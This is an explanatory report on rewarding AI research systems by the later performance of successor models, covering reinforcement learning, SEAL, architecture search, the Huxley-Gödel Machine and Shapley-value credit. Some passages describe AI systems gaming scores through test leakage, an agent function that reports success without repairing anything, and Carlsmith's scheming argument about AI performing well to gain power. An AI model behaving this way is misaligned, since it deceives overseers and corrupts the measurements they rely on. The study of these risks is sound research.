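# Delayed credit assignment when research results appear only in successor models

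## What does it mean to reward AI research by its effect on later models?

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to build new ones. An AI system that does AI research and development, called a research system here, may propose a training method, write the code for it or run the experiments that test it. Some of that work ends up in a successor model, which the company trains later. Delayed credit assignment is the problem of rewarding a research system for such work when nobody can tell how useful the work was until the successor exists.

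One approach is for the company to train the successor, measure how well it performs, and use that measurement as a training reward for the research system that contributed to it. This is an outcome reward, meaning that developers compute it from what happened after the work was done. It is based on what the company wants, the quality of the successor, while any earlier measurement is a guess about that quality. But the score arrives weeks or months late, and the single score reflects the combined work of many people and many AI systems. Safety researchers also worry that training on distant consequences might produce a system with goals about distant consequences, which could give it reasons to interfere with whatever happens in between.

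### How a reward changes a system

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The system follows a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, such as instructions, code and the output of earlier commands. An action is the next piece of text or, in larger units, the next command or code edit. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities.

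A reward is a number that the training process attaches to what the system did. An episode is a stretch of activity that developers treat as one unit, such as a single coding session, though Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word for the span of time over which training actually puts pressure on the system, which may be longer or shorter. Most steps of a coding session earn nothing. The reward comes at the end, when the tests pass or fail, so the training process needs a way to score the early steps too. It uses the return, the sum of all the rewards that follow an action:

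Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward right after the action at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to an immediate one. If a session has three steps that earn 0, 0 and 10, and γ is 0.9, the return is 8.1 for the first step, 9 for the second and 10 for the third. All three steps get 10 if γ is 1, but only the last does if γ is 0, because each action is then credited only with its immediate reward. Researchers call this myopic optimization.

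Policy-gradient methods turn returns into learning. In the simplest version the system acts, the training process computes the return of each action, and it then adjusts the parameters θ (theta):

θ ← θ + α · (Gₜ − b) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

The term π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that probability fastest. The step size α (alpha) is a small number that limits the size of each update, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the normal return in that situation. The update makes an action more likely if the return that followed was better than usual and less likely if it was worse, in proportion to the difference.

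### Finding out which action deserves the credit

The rule reinforces actions that came before a good result, whether or not they caused it. Suppose a system renames a variable, then fixes a bug, and the tests pass. Both actions get the same positive return. Over thousands of sessions, the credit for renaming averages out, because sessions without it succeed just as often. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment (2022)* traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and defines credit assignment as determining the contributions of actions towards outcomes. According to the paper, an agent with unlimited data eventually finds the actions that lead to reward. With less data, credit for the wrong actions misleads the agent and slows its learning.

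Discounting is a crude remedy because it favors actions close to the reward, assuming that recent actions matter most. As *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* points out, that assumption fails where rewards are delayed, since the decisive action may have come early. Developers can also shape the reward by giving small rewards for intermediate steps that they believe lead to the goal. Or they can train a critic, a second model that predicts the return from the current situation, so that the training process can immediately score an action against the prediction. Credit assignment then depends entirely on the critic, and errors in its predictions become errors in what the system learns.

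*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2023)* describes credit assignment as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. The difficulties it lists include delayed effects, different routes to the same situation, and actions that have no influence. All three occur in AI research, where months can pass before a result appears, two research systems can reach the same idea by separate routes, and many changes to a training method do nothing.

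When research is rewarded by its effect on a successor model, credit has to be traced back through time and also divided among many contributors. A lone agent in a coding session doesn't have to share credit this way. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's count of about 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, in addition to human staff. If the successor is better than its predecessor, someone has to decide how much of the gain came from a new data filter, a change to the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts parameters during training), and the extra computing power the company used.

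### One contribution, from idea to deployed model

Companies train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it junk. A research system might propose a data filter, a program that scans the collection and drops pages likely to make the model worse, such as garbled text or near-copies. The filter is a contribution, meaning one piece of work that the company can include in a later model or leave out. The table lists the steps from proposing the filter to publicly releasing a model that uses it, with rough durations that will differ between laboratories.

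| Stage | What developers can measure | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Nothing yet except a reviewer's opinion | Minutes to hours |
| Small test | The difference between two small models, one trained with the filter and one without | Hours to days |
| Merged recipe | Whether the gain survives next to other changes, in medium-sized trial runs | Days to weeks |
| Full training run | The error rate of one large model on text it has not seen | Weeks to months |
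| Evaluation | The finished model's scores on capability and safety tests | Days to weeks |
| Deployment | Usage, revenue, complaints, accidents and misuse | Months |

AI systems already do very well on work with quick, clean feedback like that of the small test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats at every model release. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster with the same result. The goal and the correctness checks are fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x by April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

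Success at small scale does not always carry over to production-scale models. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic reported, however, that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A reward based on the small test would have been nearly the maximum, while one based on the full-scale model would have been lower and come later.

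At the merging stage, the filter becomes one part of a larger training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of AI research as a process of trying to integrate an improvement into one of the company's core models. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior, and put the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the whole process. An excellent filter may therefore get no reward because an unrelated bug spoiled the run, while a useless one may be rewarded because it was included in a successful run.

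Judging by Anthropic's own evaluations, the wait for a successor model was at first roughly half a year. The company tested Opus 4 in May 2025, its best model in November 2025 was Opus 4.5, and by April 2026 it was reporting results for Mythos Preview. The pace then picked up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dates Claude Opus 5.5 to September 22, 2026 and Mythos 5.2 to November 9, seven weeks later. Unreleased models have come even closer together. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026.

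Feedback on something like a data filter takes longer than it would seem from these dates. A company can release several models that share one round of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from most of its text, and a filter on pretraining data takes effect only when a new round starts. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic has moved the start of its next round from November to January. A filter ready in November 2026 would go unused until then, and the model would still have to be trained and evaluated. Results from deployment take longer still. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, which delayed by four months any evidence of how the general public used it.

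If a research system takes one action every ten seconds and the successor's score arrives 90 days after the filter, about 778,000 steps separate the two. Even with a discount factor γ of 0.9999, the score shrinks by a factor of roughly 10³⁴ over that many steps. For half of it to survive, γ would have to be about 0.9999991. Developers can avoid the shrinkage by setting γ to 1, or by treating the filter as one action with one late reward. But with γ at 1, all 778,000 steps get full credit for the score, including the useless ones.

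The delay also makes it unclear which system to reward. If new models finish training every month or two but the score takes three months, the research system that wrote the filter has probably been replaced by the time its reward arrives. The company can train the old version, which it may no longer use, or train a newer version on a record of the old version's work.

A company can still use late results to choose what to keep, but this is different from rewarding the system that did the research. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the self-improvement loop as a chain of functions. The current system generates a candidate version of itself, an assessment attaches feedback to the candidate, and a retention step selects the version that goes into the next round. If a research system writes a filter and the laboratory keeps it because the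 successor did well, that is retention. The filter stays in the recipe, but the research system's parameters don't change. An outcome reward would also use the successor's score to update those parameters, making the system more likely to do that kind of work again.

### A reward does not install a goal

When developers reward a research system for better successors, they make the actions that came before better successors more likely. The update rule contains actions, probabilities and returns, but no goal. The system's resulting goal, if it has a consistent one, depends on how the changed parameters happen to work, so developers have to infer it even though they chose the reward.

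Four research systems could submit the same training-data filter and receive the same reward while pursuing different goals: models that are useful to people, high scores on the company's tests, adoption of their own proposals, or the reward itself. As long as useful models score well and good proposals are adopted, training does not favor any of these goals over the others. But a looser filter might let test questions leak into the training text, which would raise the successor's score without making the successor any better. The systems that aim at scores or reward would have a reason to submit that filter, while the system that aims at useful models would have a reason not to.

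Carlsmith makes a general and more worrying version of this argument. He supposes an AI system that pursues goals coherently and understands how its developers are training it. If performing well in training is a good way to gain power later, a very wide range of goals would lead such a system to perform well, while the harmless goals that fit good performance are much more specific. He calls a system that performs well to gain power later a schemer. For a somewhat better-than-human system that developers train with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks, he subjectively estimates about a 25% chance that scheming accounts for a substantial part of its good performance.

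He also gives substantial counterarguments. Counting the goals that fit good performance can mislead, because it ignores how strongly training pushes against some of them. Before a system understands its training, any goal that lowers its reward is penalized directly. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may hurt its performance, and developers could deliberately increase this effect. The argument dates from 2023 and rests on reasoning about training, so it cannot settle how tightly reward constrains goals in any particular system. It does establish that rewarding a system for better successors does not, by itself, make the system want them.

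### How much AI research AI systems now do

The question has become practical because AI systems now do a substantial share of the work at some AI laboratories, according to the laboratories' own figures for 2026. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that by August Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI says that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor.

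According to Mint, Claude "leads" a task when it can do the bulk of the work after one broad instruction, with a person overseeing it. In no area of its research did Anthropic find Claude working without any human involvement, and people still choose the goals at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality. At OpenAI, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, caution that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice.

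METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

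Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability improvement. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

OpenAI's account covers agent usage, code, experiments, success rates and computing power, but does not mention training research systems with their successors' scores as the reward. This is weak evidence about what happens inside the company, and weaker still about other laboratories. Public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Researchers have already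 built this arrangement on a much smaller scale. In SEAL, one of the methods that Zhou and colleagues survey, a language model writes material for its own further training and is rewarded according to the updated model's performance.

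## Which systems are already scored by the models they help to make?

SEAL is one of several working systems that are scored on something they made. Some of these systems design neural networks, and others write training data or edit the program that runs an AI agent. In each case, researchers build the product, test it and feed the result back to the system.

As with the data filter, the result can either train the system that made the product (its author) or only decide which product to keep. Zhou and colleagues divide self-improvement methods in nearly the same way. Their parametric methods change a model's parameters (its weights), while their non-parametric methods change the harness, meaning the instructions, memory, tools and program code around the model. Choosing which product to keep can still change the system if that product becomes the next author.

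### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network, the controller, to design other networks. For each layer of an image-recognition network, the controller picks settings such as the size and number of the pattern detectors. Software builds a network with these settings, called the child network, and trains it from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled pictures. The reward is based on the child's accuracy on 5,000 pictures that it did not train on. The controller learns by the policy-gradient rule with γ at 1, and the baseline is a running average of earlier designs' accuracies. All the settings in a design share one reward, so it takes many designs to identify the useful settings. Zoph and Le used 12,800 designs, training 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The search took two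 weeks, according to a survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023).

The scores in this experiment both trained the controller and picked the winning design. After further tuning, that design had an error rate of 3.65% on the test pictures, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier network of a similar kind. Zoph and Le computed the test score only once, for the winner, so the search could not adapt to the test pictures. Later versions of the method computed rewards faster by letting child networks share weights.

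### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL puts a language model in the controller's place. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, wanted to get new facts into a model's weights, so that the model could answer questions about a passage without having the passage in its input. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen text, does little when the text is just the passage. SEAL therefore has the model write a self-edit first. Here the self-edit is a list of the passage's implications, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on the passage and this list. Their Algorithm 1 repeats six steps:

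1. Draw a passage C and a set of questions τ (tau) about it.
2. Have the model, with its current parameters θₜ, write a self-edit SE from C.
3. Fine-tune a copy: θ′ₜ ← SFT(θₜ, SE), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.
4. Have the copy answer the questions without seeing C.
5. Compute the reward r from the answers.
6. Update the original model: θₜ₊₁ ← RL_Update(θₜ, r, SE).

The copy's only job is to produce a score. Step 6 changes the original model and makes it more likely to write self-edits like the ones that worked. In its basic form the reward is binary:

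r(SE, τ, θₜ) = 1 if fine-tuning on SE improves the model's performance on τ, and 0 otherwise

For the passages, Zweiger and colleagues used a stricter version in which the model wrote five self-edits per passage and only the best received a reward of 1. Standard reinforcement learning methods proved unstable, so the researchers discarded every self-edit with a reward of 0 and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. With rewards of 0 and 1, this matches a policy-gradient update without a baseline. Every word in a winning self-edit gets the same credit, whether or not it was useful.

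Credit assignment between self-edits is much easier. The five copies start from identical weights and learn about the same passage, so any difference between their scores comes from the self-edit or from chance. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers fine-tuned on each self-edit three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. One round of 50 passages took 750 fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two GPUs. The two rounds they ran produced 100 winning self-edits from 1,500 fine-tuned copies.

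The researchers then tested the method on 200 new passages from SQuAD, a collection of texts with questions about them. Without the passage in the input, a model fine-tuned on the bare passage scored 33.5% and SEAL scored 47.0%. Reinforcement learning on the outcome reward accounts for 7.3 points of that gain, since the untrained model's self-edits already reached 39.7%. Self-edits by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 46.3%. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on all 200 passages together, SEAL scored 43.8%, against 41.0% for the untrained model's self-edits.

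An appendix to the paper reports that asking the untrained model for "a long list of implications" instead of "a list" raised accuracy from 39.7% to 49.3%, a larger gain than the 7.3 points from 1,500 fine-tuning runs. But the gains from prompting and training can add up. Two rounds of reinforcement learning added between 2.5 and 11.4 points to the accuracy of each of the five prompts that the researchers tried.

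The second experiment used ARC, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Here the self-edit specifies which altered copies of the examples to train on, such as rotated or flipped ones, and how fast and how long to fine-tune. The success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% after reinforcement learning. The test was small, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles, so this was a rise from 8 to 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also chosen only puzzles that the small model could solve with good fine-tuning settings, and one fixed configuration designed by humans solved all eight, so the model may have needed to learn little more than one good configuration.

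Rewards can also become outdated. A self-edit's value depends on the weights of the model that trains on it, so a reward collected with an older version may be wrong for the current one, for example because later training has already taught the same facts. Zweiger and colleagues avoid this by writing and scoring every self-edit with the current model. A company that waits three months for a score cannot do this. Even if it trains its newest research system on the old record, the reward measures what the work was worth to an earlier model.

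SEAL's reward is also narrow, since it covers only questions about the current passage. When the researchers applied self-edits in sequence, keeping each change, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages.

### Research agents that learn from the models they train

In SEAL the author and the product start as the same model. Zweiger and colleagues suggest separating them by having a teacher model write the training data and rewarding it for a student's improvement. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained research agents that are separate from the models they produce. The agents are language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters that work on Kaggle competitions, which are public contests to build the best predictive model for a dataset. An agent reads the task, writes code that trains a model, checks the result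 and revises the code over several turns. The final solution gets a score between 0 and 1.

The agent makes several independent attempts at each task, and the training process compares each score with the group's average. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.35 and the last attempt gets +0.25. The update then makes everything the agent did in that attempt more likely.

The agents' weights changed in response to the scores of models they had trained, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. On competitions they had not trained on, the smaller agent's average position on the human leaderboard rose from the 7th percentile to the 15th, and the larger agent's from the 10th to the 19th. Both also improved on a second benchmark whose tasks did not overlap with the training set. On both benchmarks, the smaller agent beat a 48-billion-parameter model that had not had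 this training. Both agents are still far from strong human competitors.

The training took 883 GPU-hours for the smaller agent and 1,174 for the larger one. Yang and colleagues attribute most of that time to running the agents' code. A GPU can generate text for many attempts at once, but every solution needs its own isolated environment to load data and train models. They cut the total to about a third by predicting most scores instead of measuring them. Waiting for real results was the bottleneck even though the agents were building small predictive models that never replace the agents themselves.

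### When the score only picks the winner

Many research agents learn nothing lasting from the scores of the models they train. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which an agent edits a training script, trains a model, checks its score on a validation set (examples kept out of the training data), and decides what to try next. After a fixed number of rounds, it reports its best model. The scores guide the agent's next attempt and determine which model it reports, but the agent's weights don't change.

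If an agent tries hundreds of models on the same validation set, the best-scoring model may have won because of quirks in those examples, and its reported error will then be lower than its error on new data. Picking the highest of many noisy scores is enough to cause this, even if no one intends it.

In some cases the scores are used to compare agents. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports a test in which an agent gets ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model by further training, with four starting models. GPT-5.4 averaged 23.21 points on the benchmark with an ordinary command line, and 26.94 with tools that supply ready-made procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. The benchmark scores the models that GPT-5.4 trained, but the test uses those scores to compare the tools, and GPT-5.4 itself does not change.

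Population-based training also works by selection. It trains many models in parallel and replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. Other methods, such as *VACE* (2026), combine selection with reinforcement learning. *VACE* updates an agent's weights with reinforcement learning, then uses a comparison on validation tasks to decide whether to keep a proposed revision of the harness before the next stage of training. The check helped because some proposed revisions made the agent worse. On two benchmarks, the method had higher average test scores than training the weights alone or accepting revisions without a check.

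### Crediting an agent for its descendants

An agent can also produce its own successor. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, studied coding agents that edit their own harness, the program that runs them. Each rewrite produces a child agent that can do the same, while the underlying language models stay fixed. The versions form a family tree, and the researchers test them on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects that the agent has to fix.

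The search must repeatedly decide which agent should produce the next child. Two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), favor agents that score well themselves. Wang and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because a high scorer may have descendants that never get any better, while a mediocre agent starts a productive line. They define clade metaproductivity (CMP) to measure this. A clade, a term from biology, is an agent together with all its descendants:

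CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all agents a′ in the clade of a when the search ends ]

U is an agent's benchmark score, the share of tasks it solves, and E is the expected value. An agent's CMP is thus the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end. It works like an undiscounted return in which the only reward comes at the end of the search. Since nobody knows this value while the search is running, Wang and colleagues estimate it from the tests so far:

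estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade of a ÷ all tests taken in the clade of a

Suppose agent A produces agent B, and B produces agent C. A passes 10 of 20 tests, B passes 4 of 10, and C passes 16 of 20. By their own scores, A (50%) looks like a better parent than B (40%). B's clade contains B and C, which together passed 20 of 30 tests, so B's estimate is 67%. A's clade contains all three agents, which passed 30 of 50, so A's estimate is 60%. B ranks above A because C's results raise B's estimate more than A's. C has no descendants yet, so its estimate is its own score, 80%.

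C has had more tests, so it counts for more in B's estimate. Wang and colleagues intend this weighting. Their method gives more tests to agents that are doing well, so the weighting pulls the average toward the best member of the clade. To choose the next parent, the method draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centered near its estimate and picks the agent with the highest number. Agents with few tests have wide distributions, so they are still chosen occasionally. The method also limits how fast the tree grows, allowing roughly 55 agents over 800 tests.

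Wang and colleagues checked whether current scores predict descendants' scores. For every agent in each finished search tree, they compared the number that had guided the search with the best score any of the agent's descendants reached. For their own method, they left out the agent's own tests and the branch containing that best descendant, so that the estimate did not include the result it was meant to predict. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect linear agreement and 0 is none. In the weighted columns, agents with more test results behind their estimate count for more. Polyglot is a second coding benchmark.

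| Method | What guides the search | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM | The agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Scores across its clade | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its best descendant did, accounting for roughly 8% to 20% of the variation (the squares of the correlations in the first two rows). The case for the clade estimate is less clear. Its lead over SICA on SWE-bench shrinks from 0.33 to 0.07 in the unweighted figures, and each row comes from a different search tree, so the methods did not rate the same agents. Scores from a handful of tests are also noisy, which lowers a correlation even where the underlying link is strong.

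For rewarding AI research, the bigger limitation is that the clade estimate needs descendants. It predicts how one branch will do from how its sister branches did, so until someone has built and tested those branches, a new agent's own score is the only evidence available.

The search produced better agents. All three methods started from an agent that solved 40% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. With a limit of 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.67%), against 32 (53.33%) for DGM and 30 (50%) for SICA, which had broken down with repeated errors after 360 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours and DGM used 1,231, though some of the difference came from running edits and tests in parallel. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the best agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. That agent also solved 40.1% of tasks from a related benchmark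 that the search had never used, against 34.8% for its ancestor, so its improvement was not limited to the tasks used in the search.

Clade scores assign credit by descent, whether or not an ancestor's changes caused its descendants' success. Wang and colleagues print part of the code of one agent from their search, including an error-resolving function that only logs the repair it would attempt and then returns a success flag. If that agent's descendants do well, the estimate credits the entire edit, including the function that repairs nothing. Descent can become hard to trace, too. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, a later relative described by Zhou and colleagues, an agent's edits also draw on a comparison with an agent from another line, so a success may have several ancestors and no single branch to credit.

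### Why a frontier training run is different

All these systems can be wrong often because each score takes little compute and arrives quickly. Zoph and Le's search ran for two weeks on 800 GPUs, which is at most 21 GPU-hours per child network. A SEAL self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to score, and a test in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's main experiment averaged about 40 CPU-minutes, including the time for editing agents. Anthropic recently finished three models in four months. Even at that pace, it would take more than a thousand years to collect as many scores from frontier models (the most capable of their time) as Zoph and Le's controller learned from.

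Repeating a training run is a harder problem, and faster training would only partly solve it. A company can run a benchmark on a finished model as often as it likes, but it can't easily retrain the model from the same starting point without one research system's data filter. SEAL does the equivalent hundreds of times in a few hours by fine-tuning copies of the same model on different texts.

Deployment can't be repeated under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues assume that the test environment resets after every test and that earlier tests don't influence later ones. Neither is true of deployment, where users learn what a model is good for, competitors respond to its release, and test questions that appear online can end up in the next model's training data. If the reward includes revenue or accidents, each successor therefore gets only one trial.

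Wang and colleagues also assume that only the final agent matters, so a bad intermediate version wastes only a little computing time. Under these assumptions, they show that a search with exact knowledge of CMP could match a Gödel Machine, a theoretical program proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003 that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. The original Gödel Machine has a single life with no repeatable trials, and the time it spends searching for a proof is time it could have spent earning reward. A company training one frontier model after another is closer to that situation than to a search that can test 55 agents and discard 54. The company bears the consequences of every model it releases, and a failed training run can delay it by months.

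## How much can a successor's score reveal about one contribution?

Suppose a company trains a successor from a recipe with 400 contributions, including a data filter, and the model scores a point higher than expected. The company would struggle to work out how much of that point came from the filter, because it trains only a few successors a year and each one combines the work of hundreds of contributors. Contributions also interact, so the filter's value depends on what else is in the recipe. By the time the score arrives, the company may also have replaced the research system that wrote the filter.

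### A toy calculation

Invented numbers can show how much the signal suffers from having few successors and many contributors. In this toy case, the successor's score is a simple sum:

S = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀₀ + ε

Each x is the number of points that one contribution adds, and it varies across successors with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. The noise ε is the part of the score that would change if the company trained and tested the same recipe again. Its standard deviation is 0.5 points.

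The company wants to know the value of one recurring kind of choice, such as filtering near-copies more strictly, which in truth adds 0.05 points. It needs a standard error of about 0.025, since an estimate has to be about two standard errors from zero before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If half of N successors include the choice and half do not, the company can compare the two averages. Each average has a variance of σ²/(N/2), where σ² (sigma squared) is the variance from everything except the choice, so:

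SE = √(4σ²/N), which gives N = 4σ²/SE²

With one shared score per successor, the other 399 contributions all count as noise:

σ² = 399 × 0.05² + 0.5² = 0.9975 + 0.25 ≈ 1.25

N = 4 × 1.25 / 0.025² = 5 / 0.000625 = 8,000 successors

At Anthropic's recent pace of about nine models a year, producing 8,000 successors would take nearly 900 years. A better benchmark would hardly help, because the other contributions account for four fifths of the variance. Even if ε were zero, Anthropic would still need about 6,400 successors.

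Controlled runs remove that larger source of noise. The company trains otherwise identical models, half with the choice and half without it. The other 399 contributions then cancel out, σ² falls to 0.25, and N is 4 × 0.25 / 0.000625 = 1,600 runs.

The toy case doesn't show how large ε is for a real frontier model, and companies may not know either. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on language-model evaluation, notes that retraining with different random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the data, is too expensive at large scale. It proposes instead measuring the spread among the last few saved versions of a single run. That spread cannot show where a second run would have ended.

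Smaller experiments suggest that run-to-run noise matters. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated a fine-tuning run, changing only the seed, and the variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar that papers usually quote, which covers only the sampling of test questions. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three seeds for its most important 3-billion-parameter configuration and single runs for most others, because of the computing cost. The main effect held across the three seeds, but one measured improvement appeared in two and reversed in the third.

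### Taking one contribution out

The most direct way to value a contribution is a leave-one-out ablation, in which the company retrains the model without it and compares the scores. Doing this once for each of the 400 contributions takes 401 runs. Each comparison subtracts one noisy score from another, so its error is √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71 points. That is 14 times the value of the choice in the toy case. Reducing the error to 0.025 for all 400 would take well over 100,000 runs, even if every comparison shared the same full-recipe runs.

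Difference rewards turn the ablation into a training signal. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, study teams of agents that all receive the same reward, which makes it hard for any one agent to learn what its own actions contributed. The difference reward for agent i is:

Dᵢ = R(a₁, …, aᵢ, …, aₙ) − R(a₁, …, cᵢ, …, aₙ)

R is the team's reward, aᵢ is what agent i did, and cᵢ is a default action put in its place. For a data filter, the default could be no filter or the previous model's filter, and the two can give quite different rewards. A variant avoids choosing a default by averaging the reward over the actions the agent would normally take. Castellini and colleagues prove that subtracting this average leaves the expected update unchanged, as the baseline b does in the policy-gradient rule. Subtracting it also removes some of the noise from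 the other agents.

The second term in the formula is counterfactual, so computing it requires a known reward function or a simulator that researchers can reset and run again. For cases where neither is available, Castellini and colleagues train a network to predict the team's reward for any combination of actions. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same comparison to language models that solve a task together, scoring the result again with one agent removed. That takes only a few extra evaluations per prompt, but for a successor, each evaluation would require a training run.

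### Testing every contribution in the same runs

A factorial design needs far fewer training runs than 400 equally precise separate ablations. The company trains 1,600 models, each with a different half of the contributions, and balances the choice so that any two contributions appear together in a quarter of the runs. To estimate the filter's effect, it compares the 800 models that have the filter with the 800 that don't. The other contributions are equally common in both groups and cancel out, so the standard error is again √(4 × 0.25 / 1,600) = 0.025. The company can regroup the same 1,600 scores by each of the other contributions to estimate all 400 effects.

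Researchers have used a similar design to value training data. *Datamodels* (2022) describes training many classification models on random subsets of a dataset, then fitting a linear model that predicts a trained model's output from the examples it was trained on. *DsDm* (2024) notes that this regression recovers the true linear effects given enough trained models, but that training them takes a lot of compute.

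A frontier company would have to train 1,600 models that each lack half of its improvements, and it would probably release none of them. The design also assumes that the effects of contributions add up. The 400 contributions form 79,800 pairs, far too many for 1,600 scores to separate, so an interaction between two contributions can be mistaken for an effect of a third.

### Dividing credit when contributions interact

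Suppose a recipe has two filters, A and B, that remove the same junk. Either one adds 0.4 points, and using both adds nothing more. An optimizer change adds nothing on its own, but adds 0.6 points if the text has gone through at least one filter. All three together add 1.0 point. Removing either filter alone doesn't change the score, because the other removes the same junk. A leave-one-out reward would therefore give 0 to each filter and 0.6 to the optimizer change, leaving 0.4 points uncredited. These results would help a company decide whether it can drop filter B, but as training rewards they would teach both filters' authors that filters are worthless.

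The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the whole gain among the contributions. Each contribution's share is the average, over every possible order of adding the contributions one at a time, of the gain when it is added.

| Order | Filter A | Filter B | Optimizer change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, optimizer | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A, optimizer, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, A, optimizer | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
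| B, optimizer, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Optimizer, A, B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimizer, B, A | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The general formula, for n contributions, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |Z|! (n − |Z| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(Z ∪ {i}) − f(Z) ]

The sum runs over every set Z that does not contain contribution i, f(Z) is the gain from Z, and |Z| is the number of contributions in Z. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of Z come before i. The contributions' shares always add up to the total gain.

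Shares that add up to the total can still create poor incentives. Without filter B, filter A would have a Shapley value of 0.7 and the optimizer change would have 0.3. A research system that submits a duplicate of A therefore gets 0.3 points for adding nothing, while A's author loses 0.4 points and the author of the optimizer change gains 0.1.

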